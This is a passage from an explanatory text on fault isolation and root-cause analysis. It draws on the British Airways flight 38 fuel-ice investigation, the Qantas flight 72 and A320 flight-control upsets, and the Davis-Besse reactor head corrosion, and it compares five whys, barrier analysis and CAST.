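This works only if the failure appears every time the defect is present. Suppose instead that the defect causes the failure in one run out of ten. The engineer installs eight of the 16 suspect parts in a system whose other parts are known to be good, and runs it. If the failure appears, the defect is among those eight. If it doesn't, the defect may be among the other eight, or it may be among the installed parts and not have caused the failure on this run. The probability that the defect is among the installed parts has fallen only from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or 47%.

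It takes 28 clean runs to bring that probability below 5%, close to the 30 that the 3/*n* rule suggests. Four rounds could therefore take 112 runs instead of four. Even then the answer would be shaky. If every run in all four rounds is clean, the probability that the one remaining part is defective is

1/(1 + 15 × 0.9²⁸) ≈ 56%

because each of the 15 discarded parts still has a small chance of being the defective one. It is often better to look first for a condition that makes the failure frequent, such as heat, cold or vibration, and to start halving afterwards. If nobody can make the failure appear at all, as after Qantas flight 72, half-splitting by repeated tests is useless.

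Investigators could not rerun flight 38 either, but they could use the traces of that one failure to narrow down where in the fuel line the problem occurred. Fuel leaves the tank through a boost pump and enters a manifold, a pipe running across the aircraft. It then passes through a shut-off valve and the strut that holds the engine. On the engine it flows through a low-pressure pump, a heat exchanger, a filter, a high-pressure pump and the metering valve.

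The high-pressure pumps of both engines had bright, fresh marks at their outlets from *cavitation*. When too little fuel reaches a pump, its inlet pressure drops and bubbles form. The bubbles collapse on the high-pressure side, and the shock waves wear away the metal. The manufacturer had rarely seen such marks at the outlets, except on a pump that had run for several minutes at very low inlet pressure in a certification test. The restriction was therefore upstream of the high-pressure pump.

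At the other end of the line, pressure switches beside the boost pumps had given no warning, so the restriction was downstream of them. If the manifold had been blocked before the forward boost pump's connection, the engine would still have received enough fuel from the pumps beyond the blockage. The restriction therefore had to be between that connection and the high-pressure pump.

### Ruling out causes by record and inspection

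A clean record rules out a cause only if the cause would have left a trace and the instrument could have detected it. The lack of a warning from the pressure switches was useful evidence because investigators later tested the switches and found them working, and because ice on the pump inlets set off the warning in later rig tests.

*Fuel waxing* was an obvious possible cause, since the flight had crossed a region of very cold air. Wax crystals appeared in the fuel samples only at −57 °C. The tank's probe had recorded a minimum of −34 °C, but it measured only one spot, so investigators also worked out how cold the fuel could have become. On a long flight, fuel in the wing tends towards the temperature of the air layer around the wing, which can be up to 3 °C below the measured total air temperature. The lowest total air temperature was −45 °C, so no fuel could have been colder than about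 −48 °C. This limit is stronger evidence against waxing than the probe reading because it applies to the whole tank.

Investigators ruled out *electromagnetic interference* using laboratory tests and evidence from the flight. In the laboratory, engineers exposed the shut-off valve's controls to much stronger fields than passengers' devices could emit, and the valve did not move. During the flight, the radio and navigation equipment, which is more sensitive than the valve's controls, had worked normally, and the cockpit voice recorder had picked up no interference.

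*Debris* was harder to rule out because investigators found five loose objects in the fuel system, including an 11.5 cm plastic scraper that had probably been there since the aircraft was built. But the scraper lay beneath the inlet that the engine uses only when both boost pumps fail. Three scraps of tape, paper and plastic lay near the inlet of a system that removes water, and the fifth object was in a pump for the centre tank, which had stopped supplying the engines hours earlier. A camera probe found the fuel pipes clear, and debris of this kind could not have blocked the supply to both engines and then disappeared.

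The fuel samples from flight 38 also met the specification. They contained 35 to 40 parts per million of water, about as much as fuel from another 777, so the failure had occurred with ordinary fuel.

### Testing parts, then assemblies

The manufacturers tested the pumps, valves and electronic controllers under AAIB supervision and found nothing that could explain the accident. A part that passes such a test is probably not broken, but it may still be badly designed, because the test only covers conditions that somebody thought of. The best example is the fuel-oil heat exchanger, which uses hot engine oil to warm the fuel so that ice does not harm the parts downstream. The fuel enters more than 1,000 narrow tubes, and the oil flows around them. Both heat exchangers were in working order, and the design had passed its certification tests for icing. Investigators therefore had to test how the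 parts behaved together.

If an assembly test recreates a suspected cause but produces a different failure, the result counts against that cause. Engineers ruled out *aeration*, air entering the fuel, in this way. When they injected air into the fuel on a rig, pressure and flow rose and fell in large, regular cycles, and the metering valve followed these swings without opening fully. On flight 38, the fluctuations were much smaller and the valve opened fully.

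Rolls-Royce then ran a complete engine and restricted its fuel supply with metal plates with small holes. The engine's response closely resembled the accident data, and its high-pressure pump developed cavitation damage in the same place. This confirmed that the control system had reacted correctly to a fuel shortage.

The position of the restriction was harder to determine. Earlier rig tests had shown that a restriction at the heat exchanger would take effect on the first call for power, yet flight 38's engines had responded to three. When engineers put the plate between 25 and 45 feet upstream of the strut, the test engine also completed three accelerations and failed on the fourth, because it could draw on fuel stored in the pipe.

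Investigators had two possible explanations for the accident data. Either a restriction had been in place far upstream for some time, or one had formed suddenly at the heat exchanger just before or during the fourth acceleration. The upstream restriction matched the recordings more closely. Investigators preferred the heat exchanger anyway, partly because the engine tests had used warm fuel and rigid plates, which can't imitate ice that moves and packs together. Another reason was that the right engine's oil pressure fell while the engine was still accelerating, when it should have risen. Hotter, thinner oil would explain this, and oil gets hotter when the heat exchanger stops cooling it properly. This evidence rests on only a few readings, so the choice depended heavily on whether ice could block anything upstream.

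### Reproducing the failure with ice

Investigators decided against testing a whole 777, either in flight or in a climatic chamber. They could not control the weather in flight. They also calculated that ice would have to block about 95% of a component's cross-section to restrict the flow as much as on Flight 38, and that less ice would barely change the pressure. Cameras would not help, because cold fuel full of ice crystals is cloudy.

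Boeing instead built a rig with the parts of the fuel system from the boost pump's inlet to the heat exchanger, and later added most of the right-hand fuel pipes from the accident aircraft. Small-scale tests had already shown that ice crystals in fuel cling to surfaces and to one another between about −5 °C and −20 °C, which investigators called the *sticky range*. The ice was stickiest at around −12 °C, and at −35 °C very little collected on the pipes. Three hours of flow at −12 °C or −20 °C left a soft layer one to two millimetres thick. The extreme cold that had made flight 38 look unusual therefore did not cause the ice to build up.

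In the "snowball" tests, engineers injected water into cold fuel, where it quickly froze into a concentrated mass of crystals. As little as 25 ml of water could form enough ice to restrict the flow through the heat exchanger. The fuel on flight 38 would have contained up to about five litres of water, so 0.5% of it arriving at once as ice could have been enough. The ice could not block the heat exchanger if the fuel in the tank was warmer than −15 °C at a flow of 6,000 pounds an hour, or −10 °C at 12,000. Reducing the flow to idle always cleared the ice, because the hot oil then had time to melt it.

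The snowball tests used water about 100 times as concentrated as the certification rules required, and nobody had shown that such a mass could form in an aircraft. Engineers therefore let ice build up in the pipes from fuel with a realistic water content, then increased the flow to see whether the ice would come loose.

The first attempt, after three hours of ice build-up, had no effect. After six hours, ice came loose and restricted the flow through a heat exchanger without hot oil. In one test the flow fell to 6,000 pounds an hour, as on the accident flight. But ice had also collected on the boost pump's inlet screen in these tests and was probably restricting the flow there too. In the clearest test with hot oil, the inlet screen stayed clear and ice from the pipes limited the flow to 17,000 pounds an hour with the control valve fully open. This demonstrated the mechanism, but the restriction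 was less severe than in the accident.

No single test reproduced the whole failure. The engine tests showed how an engine responds to a restriction, the snowball tests showed that ice can block a hot heat exchanger, and the build-up tests showed that enough ice can collect in the pipes and break away. The case for the heat exchanger depends on these results together, and on the failure to find any other part of the relevant stretch that could collect enough ice.

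### Comparing flight 38 with 175,000 others

Investigators also had to explain why, if ordinary fuel could do this, thousands of similar flights had landed safely. Statisticians from QinetiQ, a British research company, worked with the manufacturers and the airline to compare flight 38 with about 175,000 other 777 flights. The team had second-by-second recordings for about 13,500 of them.

No single measurement from British Airways Flight 38 was unusual enough to explain the failure. Among 13,500 flights compared with it, 14 had reached the same minimum fuel temperature and 17 had been colder. But Flight 38 had also used little fuel throughout the cruise, partly because the crew had chosen a gentle climb mode for passengers' comfort. It then needed a high fuel flow on the approach, while its fuel was still very cold. It was the only one of about 35,000 flights with Rolls-Royce engines to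 have this combination, although two of 142,000 flights with Pratt & Whitney engines also had it.

That uniqueness is weak evidence on its own, because the analysts used flight 38's own highest cruise flow and highest approach flow as the limits. Almost any flight becomes unique if the limits follow its own data closely enough. 66 Rolls-Royce flights met looser limits of 10,000 pounds an hour for both flows and −10 °C on the approach. The comparison is still useful because the rig tests showed a physical role for each of the three features. Low flow allows ice to build up, high flow dislodges it, and cold fuel keeps the heat exchanger from melting it quickly.

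### The second event and the redesign

On 26 November 2008, a Delta Air Lines 777 with the same type of engine as flight 38 was flying from Shanghai to Atlanta when its right engine lost power at 39,000 feet. The fuel was at −22 °C, as it had been on flight 38. Fuel flow stayed at about 5,000 pounds an hour, and for 23 minutes the engine did not respond to commands for more thrust. The engine recovered when the crew reduced power to idle during a descent.

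This event supplied much of what the Heathrow data lacked. The recordings covered the whole failure and showed the oil heating up as the restriction developed, then cooling when it cleared, which is consistent with ice on the heat exchanger. The recovery at idle also matched the rig tests, and debris or a faulty pump would not easily explain it.

After the event, analysts also stopped treating fuel below freezing at take-off as part of the dangerous combination, because the Delta flight had taken off with warmer fuel. About 0.3% of the flights examined had a combination of temperature and flow similar to the Delta flight's. The restriction on the Delta flight had grown gradually, and the analysts' search program detected it only several minutes after it began, so milder cases on earlier flights could have gone unnoticed.

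Regulators had already introduced a temporary procedure in September 2008. It required crews to clear ice from the pipes by briefly applying high thrust before descending with cold fuel, and to reduce an unresponsive engine to idle. Rolls-Royce had begun redesigning the heat exchanger in June. In the original design, the tubes stuck out about 4 mm from the plate that held them, and ice could collect around their ends. The new version has tubes flush with the plate and no narrowing at their inlets. In tests it withstood soft ice down to at least −44 °C.

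European regulators made the change mandatory in July 2009. According to the FAA's *British Airways Flight 38, G-YMMM*, no further events have occurred on 777s with Rolls-Royce engines since the new part was fitted. But two Airbus A330s with the related Trent 700 engine also lost thrust because of ice on the heat exchanger. The FAA's 2010 order covered four Trent engine families, so the defect extended well beyond the aircraft where investigators had found it.

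### What remained uncertain

For the left engine, investigators could conclude only that the restriction was most likely at the heat exchanger, because the detailed recording ended too soon to show how that engine's oil behaved. They relied on the fact that the two fuel systems were similar and that a different restriction was unlikely to appear within seven seconds.

Another gap is that the ice in the build-up tests may have had different properties from ice formed in flight, as Sleight and Carter acknowledge. Engineers sprayed water into the fuel near the pump's inlet, producing a high local concentration, whereas in flight ice forms from less concentrated water, some of which comes out of solution as the fuel cools. Six-hour runs with the same batch of fuel produced anything from almost no ice to a 6 mm layer along the bottom of the pipe. This randomness may explain why other flights with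 similar temperatures and flows had no trouble, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Errors to watch for

The wreck of flight 38 contained several pieces of evidence that could have been mistaken for the cause. Both engine controllers had stored the fault code "surge detected", which normally indicates disrupted airflow through the engine. A real surge raises the exhaust temperature, but the recordings showed no such rise. A drop in pressure caused by the fuel shortage had triggered the code. Investigators also found a sticking valve in the right tank and a loose pipe joint in the left. Both were real defects, but neither could have starved the engines of fuel. A candidate cause should be accepted only if it explains the whole pattern, including the timing and the failure of both engines.

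Changing two things at once makes a result ambiguous. If a mechanic replaces a sensor and cleans its connector, and the fault disappears, either action could have fixed it. Half-splitting also changes many parts together, but the engineer draws a conclusion only about the group. A second change can also happen by chance. On Boeing's rig, a large ball of ice once formed at a steel pipe coupling that the 777 does not use. It did not form again when engineers fitted the type of coupling used on the 777. Because the ice varied so much from run to run, they could not tell whether the coupling or chance had made the difference. They would have needed several runs with each coupling to find out.

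*Tests that lack real operating conditions* can wrongly clear a part. In the heat exchanger's certification tests, the fuel contained about 600 parts per million of water, more than twice the required amount, but the water was spread evenly through it, and the tests did not include a sudden release of ice that had built up over hours. During one test, the pressure difference across the heat exchanger rose unexpectedly. Engineers thought that ice had collected in the test rig and broken loose, and a repeat test went well. They had probably seen a smaller version of what later happened on flight 38.

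Test rigs sometimes produce false effects, so engineers need a way to recognise them. Ice blocked the boost pump's inlet screen six times on Boeing's rig, and investigators attributed this to how they had added the water. They had independent evidence for ruling it out on flight 38, because such a blockage would have triggered a low-pressure warning and none had appeared. Repeating the certification test until it passed gave no such evidence about whether the failure could also happen in an aircraft.

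## Acting when the failure cannot be reproduced

The last stage of fault isolation is to reproduce the failure, but sometimes investigators can't. They then have to work from the traces of a few events and from tests in which the failure did not occur. They may never identify the trigger, but they can often still prevent the next accident, because a trigger causes harm only if the rest of the system fails to contain its effects.

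### False data on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three *air data inertial reference units* (ADIRUs) began to send out false values. These units supply the aircraft's other computers with figures such as airspeed and pitch. Two minutes later the nose dropped and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, but the drop threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. A weaker drop followed within three minutes. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

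The harmful values were for the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the flight computers push the nose down to prevent a stall. To guard against a bad reading, they compared the angles from all three ADIRUs. Normally they used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed sharply from the other values, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead. This filter stopped nearly all false spikes, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through as the remembered value expired. Flight 72 was the only known case in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340.

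The accident required two defects, one in the ADIRU and one in the filter. Engineers could find the filter's defect by studying the program, but the ADIRU worked normally after being switched off and on again, and nobody ever made it fail in a test.

### What the affected units had in common

The recorded data showed that once the spikes started, they continued until the unit lost power, so ATSB concluded that a single event had triggered them all. Many of the spikes were correct numbers with the wrong label, as if an altitude had been labelled as an angle of attack. The mix-up probably happened in the processor module after the software had checked that each air data value was within its plausible range, which would explain why the check did not catch it.

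The ATSB knew of three such failures in 128 million hours of operation by about 8,000 units. ADIRU number 4167 failed in September 2006 and again on flight 72, and number 4122 failed in December 2008. Only the failure on flight 72 caused an upset. If all 8,000 units had been equally prone to the failure, the chance of the same unit failing twice among the three would have been about 1 in 2,700. Both of unit 4167's failures happened on the same aircraft, so the aircraft could also have been the cause, but unit 4122 failed on a different one.

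The manufacturer built both units in August 2002, with processor modules only 42 places apart in the production sequence. Most other units had the same software, and 4167 had received a new version between its two failures. ATSB therefore thought these units probably had a hardware weakness. It could not determine how many other units shared it, because the manufacturer's records did not show which chip batches went into each module.

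### The search for a trigger

Investigators tested or analysed every trigger they could think of:

| Possible trigger | Main evidence | ATSB's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | A bug should have affected many units, but only two failed | Unlikely |
| Corrupted software | The stored programs in both units were correct after the failures | Unlikely |
| Hardware fault, such as a loose connection | Inspections and functional tests found nothing relevant | Very unlikely as the trigger |
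| Heat, cold or vibration | Unit 4167 passed stress tests close to its design limits | Unlikely |
| Interference from the aircraft or passengers' devices | Unit 4167 passed laboratory tests, and measurements in flight were well below the design limits | Unlikely |
| Transmissions from a naval radio station | The signal was far too weak, and other aircraft had passed the station without trouble | Extremely unlikely |
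| High-energy particle | Particle levels were normal for the altitude on all three flights | Insufficient evidence either way |

The naval station was an unlikely cause, although all three failures had happened within 1,000 km of Learmonth, Western Australia, which is close to the station's one-megawatt transmitter. Even on flight 72, the nearest of the three, the signal would have induced only about 1/25,000 of the current the aircraft's systems had to withstand. The station had also used the same frequency for over ten years. In May 2009, investigators flew the aircraft from flight 72 around and directly over the station for about two hours and found no measurable current from the transmitter in the ADIRU's wiring.

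Passing a test is stronger evidence when the test applies the suspected trigger than when it leaves the trigger to chance. Unit 4167 withstood much stronger interference in the laboratory than it had met in flight, which is good evidence that interference was not the cause. A test that left the trigger to chance would provide almost no evidence, because the unit rarely failed. It was about six years old at the time of flight 72 and had failed twice. If it had been switched on for half of that time, it had failed about once in 13,500 hours, and a 15-hour test would have had a 1 in 900 chance of reproducing the failure.

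The same problem makes high-energy particles hard to rule out. At 40,000 feet, there are about 300 times as many neutrons as at ground level, and any of them may flip a bit in a chip. The processor modules of both units lacked memory that detects and corrects such errors, and Airbus's specification did not require it. Chips' sensitivity to these particles can also vary between batches, by up to a factor of ten for chips made around 1990. That variation could explain why two units with similar modules failed and thousands of others did not.

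Engineers usually diagnose particle strikes by checking whether a fault becomes more frequent at altitudes and latitudes with more particles, but three events are too few to show such a pattern. Studies from the 1990s, adjusted for the amount of memory in this ADIRU, suggest a rate between one upset per 100 flight hours and one per 10,000. Even the lower rate would give about 12,800 upsets in 128 million hours, but only three cases of false spikes are known. A particle could therefore have been the trigger only if it hit a very specific place at the right moment, or if it hit an unusually weak chip.

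The Australian investigators (ATSB) judged radio transmissions "extremely unlikely" to have caused the failure, but did not settle whether a particle was responsible. SIDC later wrote, incorrectly, that they had used that phrase about a bit flip.

### Repairing the filter instead

Airbus first issued procedures for crews whose ADIRU sent false spikes, and then redesigned the filter. The accident required both the false spikes and the filter's defect (an AND gate in a fault tree), so removing either one prevents it. Nobody could produce the spikes on demand, but the filter is a program, so engineers can test it with recorded or invented spikes. A filter that rejects the spikes works equally well whether they come from a particle, a weak chip or a cause nobody has considered.

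Without knowing the mechanism behind the failure, the ADIRU's manufacturer could do little to prevent it, so the company undertook to make the unit's built-in tests more likely to detect the failure.

The numerical certification rules did not require a new filter. The ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and one case in 28 million hours was within the permitted rate for that class. Service experience will also be slow to confirm the repair, because at the old rate the fleet would have to fly about 84 million hours for a 95% chance of seeing another case. The evidence that the repair works therefore has to come from analysis and testing of the filter.

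A weakness of making a system tolerate a failure is that engineers have to anticipate what the failure will look like. The old filter was meant to provide this kind of protection. Its designers put it through peer review, a safety assessment and simulation in 1991 and 1992, but did not fully consider frequent spikes from one unit. The defective units may also stay in service and send false data to other systems, so it mattered that Airbus also reviewed how the flight computers handled other values from the ADIRUs.

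### JetBlue flight 1230 and the A320 recall

Airbus had only one event to work from after an A320 pitched down on JetBlue flight 1230 in October 2025. The airline reported a fault in ELAC 2, one of the two elevator and aileron computers, and said it had replaced the unit, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. After its simulator tests left a bit flip as the only candidate cause, Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In its alert to airlines, Airbus mentioned "solar flares" and limited the problem to one type of computer, the ELAC B, running software version L104, AeroMorning reports.

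The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to modify or replace these computers before the next flight because it feared that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. It allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place that could do the work. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 recalled aircraft were still waiting for the change.

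Space weather specialists doubted the solar explanation. Solar particles reach flight altitudes in large numbers only during occasional bursts, and SIDC notes that there was none on 30 October. Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer, in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), called the word "intense" "somewhat puzzling", because the aircraft would have encountered only normal radiation for its altitude. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system arrive all the time, so they are the more likely source of a damaging particle on a quiet day.

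If the failure required a solar storm, airlines could watch the forecasts and avoid the worst routes. But if an ordinary cosmic ray is enough, every flight with L104 is exposed, and airlines have to remove the software.

A solar storm on 11 November, before the recall, briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times the normal level, yet EASA's directive of July 2026 describes only one pitch-down. The lack of a second is weak evidence against radiation as the cause, because a few hours at ten times the normal level add no more exposure than a day or two of ordinary flying.

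It is also unclear how new software could make a computer more vulnerable to particles. In the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Peter Ladkin could think of only one way, which was to remove code that had protected an earlier version, though he began to consider others. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check and that the software itself did not protect well enough. He presents this as a guess because Airbus had released no further details by May 2026.

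Going back to the previous version was still reasonable, because if L104 introduced the defect, removing L104 removes it, whether or not radiation was the trigger. The timing supports the view that L104 introduced it. Suppose L104 had flown 5% of all the hours flown with this type of computer, and earlier versions had never caused such a drop. A failure unrelated to the version would then have had only a 1 in 20 chance of occurring on L104. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reasoned similarly when they withdrew a change from one model even though they could not reproduce a compiler bug on it.

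The public evidence for the A320 repair is still weaker than that for the A330 repair. The ATSB explained which pattern of spikes got past the A330's old filter. For the A320, outsiders have to rely on Airbus's finding that the earlier software is safe. If the defect is in the hardware, or in code that both software versions share, it is still in the fleet.

According to NTSB Reports, the NTSB has not yet named a cause in the US investigation, though it had the ELACs examined at their manufacturer, Thales, and sent other components to their makers for tests. EASA's July directive does not mention radiation and still calls Airbus's assessment preliminary. Yet a working paper for a regional safety meeting of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, describes vulnerability to solar flares and cosmic radiation as the "specific root cause". Repetition like this can make a provisional diagnosis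 seem established without any new evidence.

### How much elimination can prove

Airbus reached its diagnosis by elimination. It listed the possible causes and accepted the only one it could not rule out, so the diagnosis would be wrong if the list omitted the actual cause.

Suppose that engineers list four causes and, before testing, give each a 20% chance. The remaining 20% is for causes that nobody has thought of. Tests then rule out three of the four. The probability of the last listed cause is now

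0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 50%

and the probability of an unlisted cause has also risen to 50%. Ruling out other candidates can't change the balance between these two, because none of the tests compared them. If each test also had a 10% chance of clearing a cause that was really to blame, the last listed cause would have a probability of only 43%.

The remaining cause becomes more likely when engineers find a result that it predicts and an unknown cause would not. For flight 38, engineers grew ice in a fuel pipe and saw it restrict the flow. For the A320, they could flip bits in a computer running L104 and look for a drop of four to five seconds, then repeat the flips with the older software. If only L104 produced the drop, the case for a bit flip would be much stronger. The public accounts do not show whether Airbus did this.

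Bit flips need particular care because they are hard to rule out. They often leave no trace after a restart, and the ATSB notes that it is difficult to establish one as the cause except by excluding everything else. If no test could have ruled out a bit flip, then its being the last explanation left is only weak evidence for it. Otherwise, bit flips caused by radiation would become the standard explanation for any computer failure that investigators can't reproduce.

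The ATSB's wording on flight 72 is a better model. The ATSB kept particles on the list of possible causes and said that the evidence was insufficient. When investigators draw up such a list, they can also include a line for "cause not listed" and ask people who did not help write the list to add to it.

### "No fault found"

Most failures that nobody can reproduce never lead to a major investigation. A mechanic replaces the suspect unit, a workshop tests it, and if it passes, the workshop records *no fault found* and returns it to service. The unit may be healthy and the defect in the aircraft's wiring. The unit may have had a temporary upset that cleared when somebody switched it off. Or it may have a weakness that appears only under conditions the test doesn't include.

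Maintenance records can help distinguish these possibilities. If the failure returns on the same aircraft after the unit is replaced, the wiring or another part of the aircraft is the more likely cause. If the failure follows the old unit to another aircraft, the unit is the more likely cause. Making this comparison requires records of serial numbers, software versions, flight conditions and workshop test conditions. A unit may still be faulty after a long period without failures. ADIRU 4167 flew for more than two years without any reported problem between its first false spikes and flight 72.

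According to ATSB, returning a unit that passes its tests can be appropriate, but this makes it hard to learn how often particles upset aircraft computers. Error-correcting memory hides more cases because units normally keep no record of the data they repair. Daniels describes a simple remedy from the Airbus A380's landing gear software, which he worked on. The software kept three copies of critical data, repaired a corrupted copy from the others, and stored a count of the corruptions in memory that keeps its contents without power. A workshop can read this count to see whether a unit's data has been corrupted in flight, even if the unit now passes every test.

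## Tracing the cause back to design and organisation

Once investigators know which part failed and how, they still have to explain why the defect arose and why nobody caught it. Rolls-Royce redesigned the heat exchanger after British Airways flight 38, for example, but that redesign does not prevent engineers from choosing inadequate tests for another part.

Nuclear power is a useful setting for this stage because US law requires plant owners to find the causes of serious problems, and the NRC publishes the criteria it uses to judge their findings. One of the best-documented cases is Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a stuck valve in 1977 foreshadowed the Three Mile Island accident.

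### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor head

Water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure carries heat away from the reactor core at Davis-Besse. It contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. A domed steel lid, the *reactor vessel head*, closes the top of the vessel. The control rods enter through metal tubes, called nozzles, in the lid.

On 5 March 2002, during a shutdown for refuelling, a contractor was repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped sideways. About 17 cm of solid steel should have held it in place. Workers found a cavity beside it that went through the steel to a thin stainless steel lining, which had been holding back the reactor's pressure although it was never meant to. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water. GAO (2004), the audit office of the US Congress, called this the most serious safety issue for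 American nuclear power since Three Mile Island.

The nozzle had developed *stress corrosion cracking*, in which a metal under tension cracks in a corrosive environment that would otherwise hardly affect it. Water leaked through the crack and turned to steam, leaving concentrated boric acid on the steel. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, tests of such leaks had shown corrosion of up to 10 cm a year. At that rate, the acid would get through the head in about 20 months, less than the two years between refuellings.

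Staff had seen signs of the leak for years, and each had a plausible explanation:

| Sign | Explanation at the time | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing, rust-coloured deposits of boric acid on the head in 1996, 1998 and 2000 | Old leaks from joints above the head, with the colour showing their age | Inspectors found no leaking joints in 1996 and only minor leaks in 1998; rust suggested that steel was corroding |
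| Boric acid in the building's air coolers, which staff cleaned 28 times from November 1998 to May 2001 | Leaking relief valves | Cleaning was still necessary after the valves' repair in May 1999 |
| A tenfold rise in water loss from unidentified leaks in late 1998 | The same valves | After the repair, the loss was still three to five times its earlier average |
| Rust on the filters of radiation monitors | Residue from a product for inspecting metal | In November 1999 a laboratory found that a steam leak was the likely source |

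A leaking nozzle would have explained all four signs, but staff dealt with them separately. They cleaned the coolers so regularly that they scheduled other jobs around the cleaning. The radiation monitors were there partly to detect leaks, but when their filters clogged, staff moved the sampling points and installed air filters. The plant also asked the NRC to relax the rules on how many leak detectors had to be working, and the NRC agreed in November 1999.

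The plant had also received two warnings about boric acid. In 1993, staff found that the acid had removed almost 3 cm of metal near a joint whose repair they had put off for a year. In 1998, the acid destroyed nuts on a valve. Both times, staff had underestimated how fast a known leak could cause damage.

In 2001, after dangerous cracks were found in another plant's nozzles, the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until spring. The NRC prepared an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

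### Five whys

The simplest way to get from the corroded steel to the organisation is to ask "why?" repeatedly. *Five whys*, a method that Toyota made popular, takes its name from the usual number of questions, though five is only a rule of thumb. For Davis-Besse, the chain might run:

1. Why did the head corrode? Boric acid leaked onto it through a cracked nozzle.
2. Why did the leak last for years? Nobody saw the nozzle or the steel beneath the deposits.
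3. Why not? Crews left some of the deposits in place at each refuelling.
4. Why? They had little time, and engineers believed that dry boric acid on hot steel was harmless.
5. Why did managers accept this? They concentrated on production and did the minimum that regulations required.

This takes an hour and needs no training, and it stops a team from settling for "the nozzle cracked". But it follows only one line of causes. After the first answer, someone could instead ask why the nozzle cracked, which leads to the choice of alloy, or why the NRC did not notice the leak. Each chain would end in a different root cause, and the method would not reveal the others. It also depends on what the team knows. If they all believe that dry boric acid is harmless, they will not name that belief as a cause.

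The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, traced the cause further back in its second investigation than in its first. In May 2002, *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (2002), by its nuclear operating company FENOC, attributed the damage to inadequate inspection of the head. Three months later, a team under the same leader examined why the inspections had been inadequate. FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002) names a production focus established by management as a root cause.

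Investigators can reduce these problems by asking "what else?" after every answer and writing down the evidence for each link. The chain then branches into something like a fault tree.

### Barrier analysis

*Barrier analysis* starts with a hazard, something it could harm (the "target"), and the barriers that should have kept the two apart. For each barrier, investigators ask whether it existed, whether people used it, whether it worked and, if not, why.

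FENOC's team took boric acid as the hazard and the reactor head as the target. It examined nearly 50 barriers, including design, training, inspection, cleaning and the system for correcting problems. Several failed in different ways. The nozzle alloy cracked. The leak detectors responded, but staff misread the response. Crews cleaned only part of the head. Staff reported the deposits but gave the reports a low priority, so nobody had to look for a root cause.

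The method is more thorough than five whys because investigators work through a long list of barriers, including some they would otherwise forget. It also suggests remedies, since each failed barrier can be repaired. But it can't find a barrier nobody has thought of, and a list tends to make barriers look independent. Suppose four barriers each miss a leak one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four miss it one time in 10,000. If one mistaken belief would disable all four, and there is a 5% chance that staff hold it, the leak gets through at least one time in 20. At Davis-Besse, the belief that dry boric acid was harmless weakened cleaning, inspection and the repair of leaking joints.

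FENOC concluded that the existing programmes would have prevented serious damage if staff had followed them. The NRC's task force warned that even a properly run programme of this kind might not detect a leaking nozzle before significant corrosion, because the acid can work so fast. Both can be right. The signs at Davis-Besse built up over several years, so a thorough cleaning in 2000 would probably have exposed the leak, but a faster leak could have caused the same damage between two properly conducted inspections. Investigators who ask only whether staff followed a programme will miss this weakness in the programme itself.

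### CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed *CAST* (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which treats an accident as a failure of control. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature by measuring it and switching the heating on or off. The control fails if the reading is wrong, the setting is wrong or the heater does not respond. In CAST, people and organisations are controllers too. They act on what they believe about the level below them and need feedback to keep that belief accurate. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* list physical design, operations, management and culture among the parts that must enforce safety together.

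An analyst begins with the loss and the safety rule that should have prevented it. At Davis-Besse, the plant's licence forbade running the reactor with any leak through its pressure boundary, which includes the nozzles. The next step is to draw the controllers, the instructions that each gives and the feedback that each receives. The analyst then asks what each controller should have done, what it believed and why that belief seemed reasonable. A shortened version for Davis-Besse could look like this:

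| Controller | Needed action | Mistaken belief | Why the belief lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant engineers | Clean the head and examine the steel | Dry boric acid does little harm | They could see only 50–60% of the head through its small openings |
| Plant managers | Find the leak before restarting | A problem is not serious until someone proves it is | They seldom entered the reactor building and waited for staff to raise concerns |
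| Association of owners of this reactor type | Check that plants could detect a leaking nozzle | Routine inspections would find a leak in time | It never verified what its members did |
| NRC | Investigate the signs together | Routine inspections would find a leak in time | Its regional managers were busy with other plants, and an inspector who knew of the deposits did not tell his supervisor |

Finally, the analyst looks for flaws in the structure as a whole. The most important one here dates from 1993, when the industry and the NRC considered almost exactly this failure and judged it unlikely because inspections would catch a leak early. That judgement depended on crews being able to see the steel. They could not, and nobody told the people who had made the judgement. An analyst using five whys might never find this gap because it lies between organisations, and one using barrier analysis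 could record "inspection failed" without noticing that a safety case relied on inspection.

CAST also tries to explain decisions without blaming people, which makes witnesses more willing to talk. But it needs a lot of information. FENOC's team did not use CAST, but its study of management gives an idea of the effort, with more than 120 interviews and about 700 documents. The nuclear industry has begun to try the method, and Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program (2024) describes its use on an incident at a working plant.

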